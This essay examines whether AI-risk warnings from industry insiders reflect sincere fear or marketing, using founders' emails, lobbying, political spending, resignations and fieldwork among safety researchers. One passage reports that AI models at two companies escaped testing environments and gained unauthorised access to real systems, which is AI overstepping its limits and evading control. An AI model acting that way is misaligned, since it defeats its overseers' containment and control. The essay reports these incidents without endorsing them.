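| Expert who profits from deployment, who reassures | 0.8 | 0.95 | 9% |

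A speaker's motive makes a warning weaker evidence without showing that it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, then hears a warning from an insider who would have given it either way. The reader's estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should fall only if the insider was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and a wish to sell shares gives no one a reason to do that. People who reject a warning because the speaker profits from it, and then grow more confident that AI is safe, are miscalculating the probability.

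A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose by giving it. For example, an insider in that position might warn with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and, because of what she would lose, only 0.02 if it isn't. Her warning would then raise the estimated probability of danger from 10 percent to about 63 percent. This is why people give so much weight to resignations and forfeited shares. The number of speakers matters less than it seems to. If ten colleagues hold the same stock and read the same forums, their warnings are not independent, and those after the first add little evidence.

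Most of the dispute over marketing is about the figure of 0.6, which represents how often people with a stake would warn if there were no danger. Critics of the companies think this rate is high, and defenders think it is low. The rate matters only when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence. The company could answer by publishing one, which outside experts could then judge. Those experts have nothing similar to inspect for his estimate of more than 10 percent, so his motives matter more in judging it.

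## Money, lobbying and resignations as evidence of motive

Nobody can directly measure how often people with a stake would warn of a danger they didn't believe in, but their conduct is easier to check. Founders write to each other, companies lobby, donors report their gifts to election authorities, and staff give up shares. Sometimes this conduct contradicts what the same people say in public.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

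Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, fell out with the other founders and sued them in 2024. Both sides released old emails to help their case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The founders wrote the earliest ones before they had a product or customers. If fear of AI had only ever been a way to advertise, it should not appear in these early emails.

In May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". Since somebody would build it, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project in which a nonprofit would own the technology and the staff would earn start-up pay, and he promised to "aggressively support all regulation". By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent to release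 any technology that might endanger humanity.

Altman had a reason to write this even if he didn't believe it. Musk was rich and had already said publicly that he feared AI, and Altman wanted his support, so the email was a pitch even though it was private. Musk's emails are better evidence, because he was often writing to people whose work he was already funding. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

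The same emails also show a lot of rivalry. Musk warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Altman also considered when to issue a warning, proposing in June 2015 to hold back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way and then present it as the result of his thinking about safety.

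In private, OpenAI's founders worried more about openness than their slogans suggested. In December 2015 they drafted an announcement about spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The theory that AI warnings are marketing predicts more fear in public than in private.

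The emails therefore count against the idea that the founders invented the danger to sell something. They are also evidence of ambition, but they don't let us separate it from fear. A founder who thinks that whoever builds AI first may rule the world could want to be first for either reason. By 2017, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*, Musk wanted OpenAI to become a for-profit company with himself as chief executive. He may have wanted the power or trusted nobody else with it.

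Litigants chose which emails to release, so the collection is not a fair sample. Still, Musk accused Altman of deceiving him about the company's purpose, and an email in which Altman mocked the danger would have been very useful to Musk. The released emails from 2015 and 2016 include no such message, though they don't show what Altman believes a decade later.

### Lobbying over state and federal bills

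Altman's promise to support all regulation did not last. In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write plans for preventing catastrophes and let the state sue them over disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than a single state, should deal with such risks. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, which would also have been federal. But a company that wanted no rules could have made the same argument, because Congress had not passed any.

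Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and the power to sue before any disaster had happened. After he made several of these changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk backed the bill although it would have covered his own AI company, xAI. California tried again in 2025 with the milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed that bill, while OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply with federal or European rules instead.

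Anthropic's record partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. SB 53 required documents that Anthropic was already publishing, so complying took it little extra work and may have taken a less organised rival more. But the law's main duties fall on the largest developers, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to keep newcomers out. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 also weakened that bill for everyone. The simplest reading is that Anthropic wants rules it can live with. We can't tell from its lobbying whether it wants them out of fear or because caution is its brand.

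Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger have been more consistent, but that is poor evidence that they are sincere. Meta and Andreessen's investment firm both opposed SB 1047. People who thought the danger was imaginary would oppose such a bill, but so would people who thought it was real and didn't want to pay for precautions.

OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One cited in Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. American lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not what it spent on each, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money went to lobbying on safety rules and how much to lobbying on chips or copyright.

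By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. If OpenAI's objection in 2024 was really to state-by-state regulation, it should now support a federal regulator, though it could reasonably ask for a single set of rules.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

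Companies and their investors also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, as reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

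Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Federal filings show that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

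Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up someone else's money for campaigning.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that Meta set up its own super PAC in California to support candidates who oppose AI regulation, with tens of millions of dollars in funding expected. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta also joined Google in backing another super PAC.

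| Company | What its leaders have said | SB 1047 | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Opposed | Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement and still warns of disaster | Asked for changes, then leaned towards support | Funds a nonprofit related to Public First |
| Google | The head of DeepMind signed the statement | Opposed | Backs a super PAC with Meta |
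| Meta | Zuckerberg called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed | Funds its own super PACs and one with Google |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult | Opposed | Its founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future |

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In the Democratic primary for his congressional run, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. One early advertisement said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

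This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI issued its warnings to obtain regulation that would help it. If that were the plan, the company's president and investors should have funded candidates who wanted to regulate AI, but they paid to defeat one. Their spending suggests the more ordinary motive of keeping rules light. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so the gift is better evidence about him than about Altman, who said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

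Public First's money is harder to interpret. Molly White, the technology critic who runs the tracker, told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". She may be right, but the laws that Public First defends bind Anthropic too, which makes supporting them a costly way to compete. Sincere concern explains the spending at least as well. Some politicians who want rules don't owe their position to either company. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he defied the White House for months, attacked AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate.

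Researchers had catalogued more than 175 of the advertisements by August, and most didn't mention AI, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in those races, made jointly with a group that supports data centres, was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Donors who avoid mentioning AI presumably think their views on it are unpopular, but that doesn't mean they privately share the public's fears.

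### Who pays for AI safety

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded more AI safety work than any other charity. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent over $300 million in the field and the FTX Future Fund about $30 million. Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund from his cryptocurrency business until the business collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

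These sums are small by the industry's standards. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, roughly thirty times what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. Bankman-Fried's business put about $500 million into Anthropic, far more than his fund gave to safety research. A machine-learning researcher who wanted to be rich would therefore have joined a company. Greed does not explain well why people live on safety grants, though someone whose salary depends on a grant has a reason to keep attention on the danger.

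The donors' investments raise a different suspicion. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic and also funds groups that want to restrict AI. Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, added up some of Tallinn's grants and found that the AI Futures Project had received over $2.5 million since 2024, the AI Policy Institute $2 million and Encode AI $516,000. Thayer implies that Tallinn's network serves Anthropic's interests. But if these groups succeed in slowing AI down, Tallinn's shares will probably lose value unless the restrictions spare Anthropic, which California's and New York's laws do not.

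In September 2026, a memo by a political adviser to President Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and calls Anthropic's links to the movement a "knot". Some of the links are real. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei, and her husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

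The adviser also has interests, because the memo came just before an election and attacks a company that had fallen out with the administration. Still, shared donors and family ties are a good reason to treat warnings from this circle as less independent of one another than they appear. Those ties can't explain Hinton's warning, since Google had employed him for the previous decade.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

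On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that in three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic he had seen both companies "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers soften this for the press but "express fear privately". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

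Several colleagues backed Coxon under their own names. Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10 percent, wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves, a process he said was moving faster than Anthropic had expected. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise develop the technology first. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei published a plan to keep building AI, though he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

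The accusation of fear marketing followed within days, because Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Marx (2026), a critic on the left, argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories impress investors. On the right, the venture capitalist David Sacks, an ally of Trump, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The Daily Wire called the resignation "an op", described Coxon as an entry-level employee and a political operative, and said he had clearly joined Anthropic intending to quit.

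Some of the facts behind these attacks are correct. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about his departure shortly before he posted, and officers of three groups that want AI restricted shared his posts within 15 minutes. He had evidently arranged publicity with a newspaper, and he may have told sympathetic people in advance, although he denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. People who resign to warn the public usually want publicity, and none of this shows that Anthropic was involved.

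The case against his character is weaker. The Daily Wire relies on a photograph of him on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that the Daily Wire says runs influence campaigns. The photograph suggests that he had some connection with Newspeak, but not that he did political work for it or for Anthropic. Calling him "entry-level" is also misleading, because he spent three years in pretraining. The Daily Wire even concedes that a company about to sell shares seems to be sabotaging itself by saying its product could kill everyone.

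Coxon did give up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. She doesn't say what the shares would have been worth. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if alarm raised the price of AI companies in general. But he named OpenAI as irresponsible and proposed a ban that would hurt it, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to raise its price.

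Others have risked more, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, one of the groups that Tallinn funds and whose officers shared Coxon's posts. Thayer treats this link as a sign of a hidden sponsor, but Kokotajlo's own experience at OpenAI gave him an obvious reason to sympathise with Coxon.

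Coxon was on national television within two days, so fame could have tempted him, but he had little reason to expect so much of it. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", he drew roughly one million views, according to Lichtenberg.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence of what staff believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Three colleagues confirmed his account of staff beliefs, and *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what a company under pressure to race would do later. He also thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China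 was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead.

According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), both companies announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. People who want to know how dangerous the systems are would learn more from such incidents than from money, lobbying or resignations. Outsiders can investigate the incidents without having to trust anyone's motives.

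### Robinson, Bengio and the decision to stay

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint is about the company's conduct, not human survival, so OpenAI could answer it by opening its procedures to outside examiners. His former job gave him a close view of those procedures, but it may also have left him with grievances against the company.

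On 8 October Bengio published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It challenges the argument that careful people must build AI first, which Altman was already making to Musk in 2015. Bengio has an interest here, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that employs AI safety researchers and might hire some of those who leave. But he also gave up the chance of a fortune in the industry by staying in academic and nonprofit research.

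Staying at a company is ambiguous evidence. A researcher who thinks extinction is possible may stay because the pay is enormous, or because she thinks a less worried person would take her place. Marks says many staff desperately want to slow down, and if so, staying doesn't prove that they are calm. If the most alarmed employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, interviewers will later find less alarm inside the companies, even if nobody has changed their mind.

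### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk from them, so the filing looks like a good test of whether Anthropic believes its own warnings.

A warning about catastrophe in such a document is nevertheless weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Lawyers list nearly every risk because omitting one can lead to expensive lawsuits, while including an unnecessary one does almost no harm. A company that thought extinction was nonsense would probably still mention it if its senior staff had publicly put the odds above 10 percent. Leaving it out would be more revealing, because the company would be risking lawsuits and contradicting its chief executive.

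Anthropic's control arrangements are more informative, since they bind the people who made them. Fortune reported in October that public shareholders get almost no say. A trust elects most of the board, and its members are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and can do so without losing any of that voting power.

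In principle this allows Anthropic to slow down against its shareholders' wishes, though it does not require the company to. A business that was using safety only as advertising would have little reason to make such an arrangement. By late November the *AI Safety Newsletter* of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, was carrying the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

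Amodei's warnings have also hurt Anthropic's standing in Washington. Curi and Caputo report that White House officials had advised against a meeting with Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird", and that the attacks on him worried investors. If the warnings are meant to increase sales, they have alienated the US government, one of the largest customers in the world. The pledges and the voting share suggest that the founders care more about control than about money. They might want control because they fear AI and trust only themselves to build it, or simply because they like being in charge.

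## Fieldwork and interviews among AI safety researchers

People's donations and the shares they give up show how much they care about AI risk, but not how they came to care. Learning that requires spending time with them. Ethnographers study a group by living or working alongside it, often for a year or more, and recording what its members do as well as what they say. In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. The information scientist Shazeda Ahmed, who admires Forsythe's work, says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that Forsythe wanted to know what people thought they were doing when they did AI.

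Fieldwork can show how newcomers pick up a belief, what earns respect in a group, and what people say in private but not in public. It is a poor way to find out how many people hold a belief, because ethnographers talk to whoever gives them access, and it can't establish whether the belief is true.

Spencer Kaplan, who is completing a doctorate in anthropology at Yale, has done fieldwork among the people who build today's AI systems. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Spencer Marc Kaplan*, a grant notice from April 2024, describes a study of how AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area reckon with what their technology may do to society. According to NYU's profile of him, *Spencer Kaplan*, these researchers build many of the most capable AI systems but often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts roughly this for those closest to a technology.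 In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Kaplan says that people in the safety scene agree that AI holds great promise and peril, but disagree on whether a hostile takeover is highly probable or merely possible.

Kaplan also told TechTarget that researchers were "kind of hitting a wall" with the design behind current language models. If many of them thought so, they were wrong, because the models kept improving quickly. An ethnographer who accurately reports what a community expects may still be repeating its mistakes.

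### How a student becomes a safety researcher

Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang examined the AI safety community in detail for *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). They treat it as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and methods for producing knowledge and who carry both into policy. They wanted to know how such a community forms and sustains itself.

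The team began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met members of the field, who formed a close group at the edge of academic events. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what sudden funding would do for them. The researchers started with the FTX Future Fund's grants. Some had gone to computer science professors who used the money to get out of a semester's teaching and never looked into the ideas behind it. The team also examined the community's career advice, forums, papers and contests. Much of its evidence is therefore what the community publishes about itself.

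The paper opens with an imagined computer science student whose story, the researchers say, resembles many real ones. The student worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums where people discuss how to do the most good. A few years later the student is building language models at a technology company and reading forum papers about safety in the evenings. The student only then realizes how much this community has shaped their life, and how much it now shapes what companies and governments think about AI. The researchers trace this influence through four sites: career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

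Much of the recruiting happens through clubs and websites. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their careers. Ahmed says that recruits tend to come from computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Many also use 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends working on problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Its job board has listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), Koehler, who runs the organisation's web programme, says that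 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus. She wants it to keep teaching effective altruist ideas and ways of thinking.

*Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes a "pyramid scheme argument" for members of the AI safety community to recruit others, which is that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post also points out that if everybody did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

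Forecasting also draws people into the AI risk debate. Forecasters estimate dates and probabilities for events such as the arrival of human-level AI, often in groups. In *Eli Lifland on navigating the AI alignment landscape*, Lifland recalls that some people who joined his weekly forecasting sessions became more interested in effective altruism and AI risk, and that he found good collaborators there. Forecasting groups can therefore influence who worries about AI as well as measure that worry, and their members' estimates are less independent than they look when listed separately.

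The community's research papers often go straight onto its forums without peer review. Ahmed attributes this to urgency, since people who expect dangerous AI soon want to build on each other's work at once. Newcomers can also enter the field through prize competitions, which let people without contacts win money and a funder's attention, although the organisers decide which questions deserve a prize. One contest offered $20,000 for arguments about AI safety, and another offered $250,000 for tests of how safe AI models are. The FTX Future Fund even offered prizes for arguments that would change its own view of AI, an openness to disagreement that would be unusual in a closed sect.

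Ahmed found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and not all of them were effective altruists. Some wore the movement's merchandise while telling her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. She thought many of them most wanted a place to discuss these subjects and be taken seriously. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings are a cynical sales campaign, at least among ordinary members, but it suggests that some people stay for the companionship and come to share the group's opinions.

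Most physicists also learned physics from assigned books and teachers they liked. The important difference between fields is whether they have ways of catching their own errors.

Ahmed is not a neutral observer. She calls the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and complains that AI safety has no clear measure of success. Her team's paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, alongside Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. The issue's editors had gathered papers that other outlets had found too negative, and contributors reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a "supportive" process. The contributors were therefore a fairly close-knit group themselves, like the community Ahmed's team studied. The team's account of recruitment is still useful because anyone can check it against the job boards and reading lists.

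### Trust in place of formal review

In most sciences, anonymous reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* shows that the AI safety community relies more on trust and familiarity. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective forum related to LessWrong, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger.

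Reputation is a reasonable way to filter work when the people awarding it are good judges. But if they all make the same mistake, they will trust newcomers who share it and think those who don't are confused. Independent checks would help, but they appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is tiny, but his statistical upper limit for the share of papers with such checks is still below 28 percent.

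The *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews show that members know about some of these problems. The interviewer spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. When asked about the community's mistakes, they mentioned relying too much on theory, being too insular and not thinking independently enough. Some thought the community had made a race more likely by supporting the leading AI companies. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may also have had a view, since not every interview covered every subject.

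These interviews can't show how common any opinion is. Everyone approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, was available, although several interviewees criticised it. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, published the results, and its founder, Adam Gleave, was interviewed and was among those who commented on the draft.

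### What the career offers

A safety career can provide a good income, close friends and a sense of purpose. Ahmed mentions people who might earn $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. Transformer estimates that the average doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Not all safety work pays well, and some is voluntary, but young people still want to do it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

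Transformer found that safety researchers in the Bay Area typically have friends, colleagues and romantic partners in the same offices or at the AI companies. Most of the field's grants come from donors with ties to effective altruism, so a researcher's funder may belong to the same circle. Ahmed describes a story about the work's purpose, in which today's researchers will be the reason humanity reaches utopia. She wants the field's leading figures to say publicly what the world could lose if they are wrong, such as money and years of people's careers.

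People may have to give up much of this if they stop believing in the danger, so they have a motive to keep warning even if the evidence weakens. But these rewards can't explain why people joined when there was little money and most academics thought the subject was absurd. Safety researchers also don't earn the most respect by sounding alarmed. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, their culture mostly rewards careful reasoning, moral scruple and "lone genius" research, and it undervalues people who build organisations.

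Membership also depends on how people define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. Under this definition, someone who tests hiring software for racial bias is a safety researcher. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, because they define the field's goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems. For them, being a safety researcher implies a belief about the future as well as a kind of work, so anyone who doubts the belief may feel like an outsider in the profession.

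### Why people who fear AI build it

Jasmine Sun, a journalist with a sociology degree, calls her reporting from San Francisco an "anthropology of disruption". *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) describes an essay she wrote for The New York Times after interviewing more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists over two and a half months. She also spoke off the record with researchers from the leading AI companies, for about an hour each. In June 2026 she discussed what she had heard with Qureshi, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Ahmed's team had studied.

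Sun asked people building AI what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Whatever their politics, almost all of them said they had no idea. Most expected AI to take a great many jobs within a few years, and it was not unusual for them to put the chance of it killing everyone at around 10 percent. Sun said she probably wouldn't build the technology if she believed this, so she asked them why they did.

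The researchers most often answered that AI would be worth the danger if it went well. They talked about curing every disease, making goods very cheap and freeing people from work they dislike. Many also reasoned, as Altman had in 2015, that somebody was bound to build it, so a worried researcher might as well stay and try to make it safer. Some added that they wanted a share of the wealth before ordinary jobs disappeared. Sun found this last reason troubling because most people can't protect themselves by getting a job at OpenAI.

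These answers explain how someone can believe the warnings and still ignore them at work. They also match what Samuel Marks wrote, under his own name, about his colleagues at Anthropic after Coxon resigned. But people who want to keep a very well-paid job also have a reason to give these answers. We can't tell from Sun's interviews whether the interviewees hold these views out of conviction or because they are convenient, and the interviewees may not know either.

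*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that safety researchers generally reject the idea that making AI safer and making it more capable are incompatible goals, but wrongly expected most of their colleagues to accept it. *What just happened?* is harsher, arguing that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. If so, the fear of AI has helped speed up its development, whatever the researchers intended.

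At one workshop, a man told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" (humans) still being in charge. She stresses that this is a minority position, but some of those who hold it are influential. Its holders don't fit either side of the usual argument, because they expect people to lose control and don't mind.

Sun also suggested that AI executives might talk about safety to recruit researchers. In their early years AI companies needed investors and scarce technical talent more than customers, and many of the best researchers cared about safety. An executive who didn't care might therefore pretend to. This version of the marketing theory is more plausible than the one about frightening the public into buying software. It also requires the researchers to be sincere, because otherwise feigned concern wouldn't attract them.

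Outsiders cannot check Sun's off-the-record interviews, and some of the researchers were her friends. She says on her website that she belongs to no camp. Her funders include the Omidyar Network and Emergent Ventures, and she depends on paying subscribers. Her interviews are good evidence that these attitudes exist inside the companies, but only rough evidence of how common they are.

### Who looks down on doomers

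In September 2025, before most of these interviews, Sun published a guide to Silicon Valley slang, *are you high-agency or an NPC?*. Sun describes being a "decel" or "doomer" as the lowest-status thing a person can be. A "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down, and the word gets some of its force from sounding like "incel". Sun thinks Silicon Valley's rival groups all believe that technology drives progress, that brilliant individuals should be free of bureaucratic control, and that markets work better than anything else. Doomers go against all three beliefs by asking officials to slow brilliant people down.

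She later told Qureshi that this is mainly true of investors and start-up founders, and less so inside the AI companies, which employ many people the investors would call doomers. Technical safety research has considerable prestige there, partly because pioneers such as Hinton take it seriously. It also has commercial value, since an AI system that doesn't do what people want is hard to sell.

Sun has noticed some founders showing off by seeming not to care about doing harm, which she calls vice signalling. Mechanize says it will automate all human labour, and Cluely has used the slogan "Cheat on everything". She fears that impressionable young people will avoid careful work because it looks timid. The theory that people warn about AI to gain status doesn't fit these circles, because people there lose status when they warn and gain it through bravado.

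People who warn of AI catastrophe can face ridicule and suspicion outside Silicon Valley too. Sun says that journalists mock colleagues who believe in existential risk, and that people in Washington are suspicious of those with links to effective altruism. Politicians and investors on the right, including Sacks and Andreessen, have taught conservatives to see "AI safety" as another form of left-wing censorship. Kaplan told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, added that using the word mostly signals that the speaker is an accelerationist.

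A venture capitalist who tells other venture capitalists that AI may kill everyone risks ridicule, and so probably means it. Saying the same thing at a safety workshop carries no such risk, and neither does laughing at doomers among investors. These observations date from before the surge of public alarm in September 2026, and "doomer" may have become less of an insult since then.

### Why machine learning researchers avoided the subject

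For years, most academics working on AI did not discuss whether it could cause human extinction. David Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist essay from April 2023, argues that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, once assumed his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that many of them didn't know the arguments.

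In his account, AI had been through several waves of hype that came to nothing. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in copying human intelligence, and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether an AI system would kill everyone, which also made the danger easier to dismiss.

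This is the kind of argument about motives that people usually direct at the warners, and it needs the same care. Krueger works on AI safety and has an interest in showing that his critics never considered the case. Some of the habits he describes were also sensible. Researchers who had seen grand predictions fail repeatedly had reason to distrust the next one, and scientists are right to prefer testable claims. But these habits only explain why people ignored the arguments. People who never looked at the arguments can't have found flaws in them, so the field's past silence was not much evidence that AI was safe.

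People warning of AI catastrophe also made themselves easy to ignore. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics were suspicious of them, as one would be of somebody trying to "recruit you to their religion". The forum LessWrong carried posts about transhumanism and eugenics alongside its technical work, and some claims about how AI would reason had little support. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that established researchers sometimes concluded that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people are most confident despite knowing very little.

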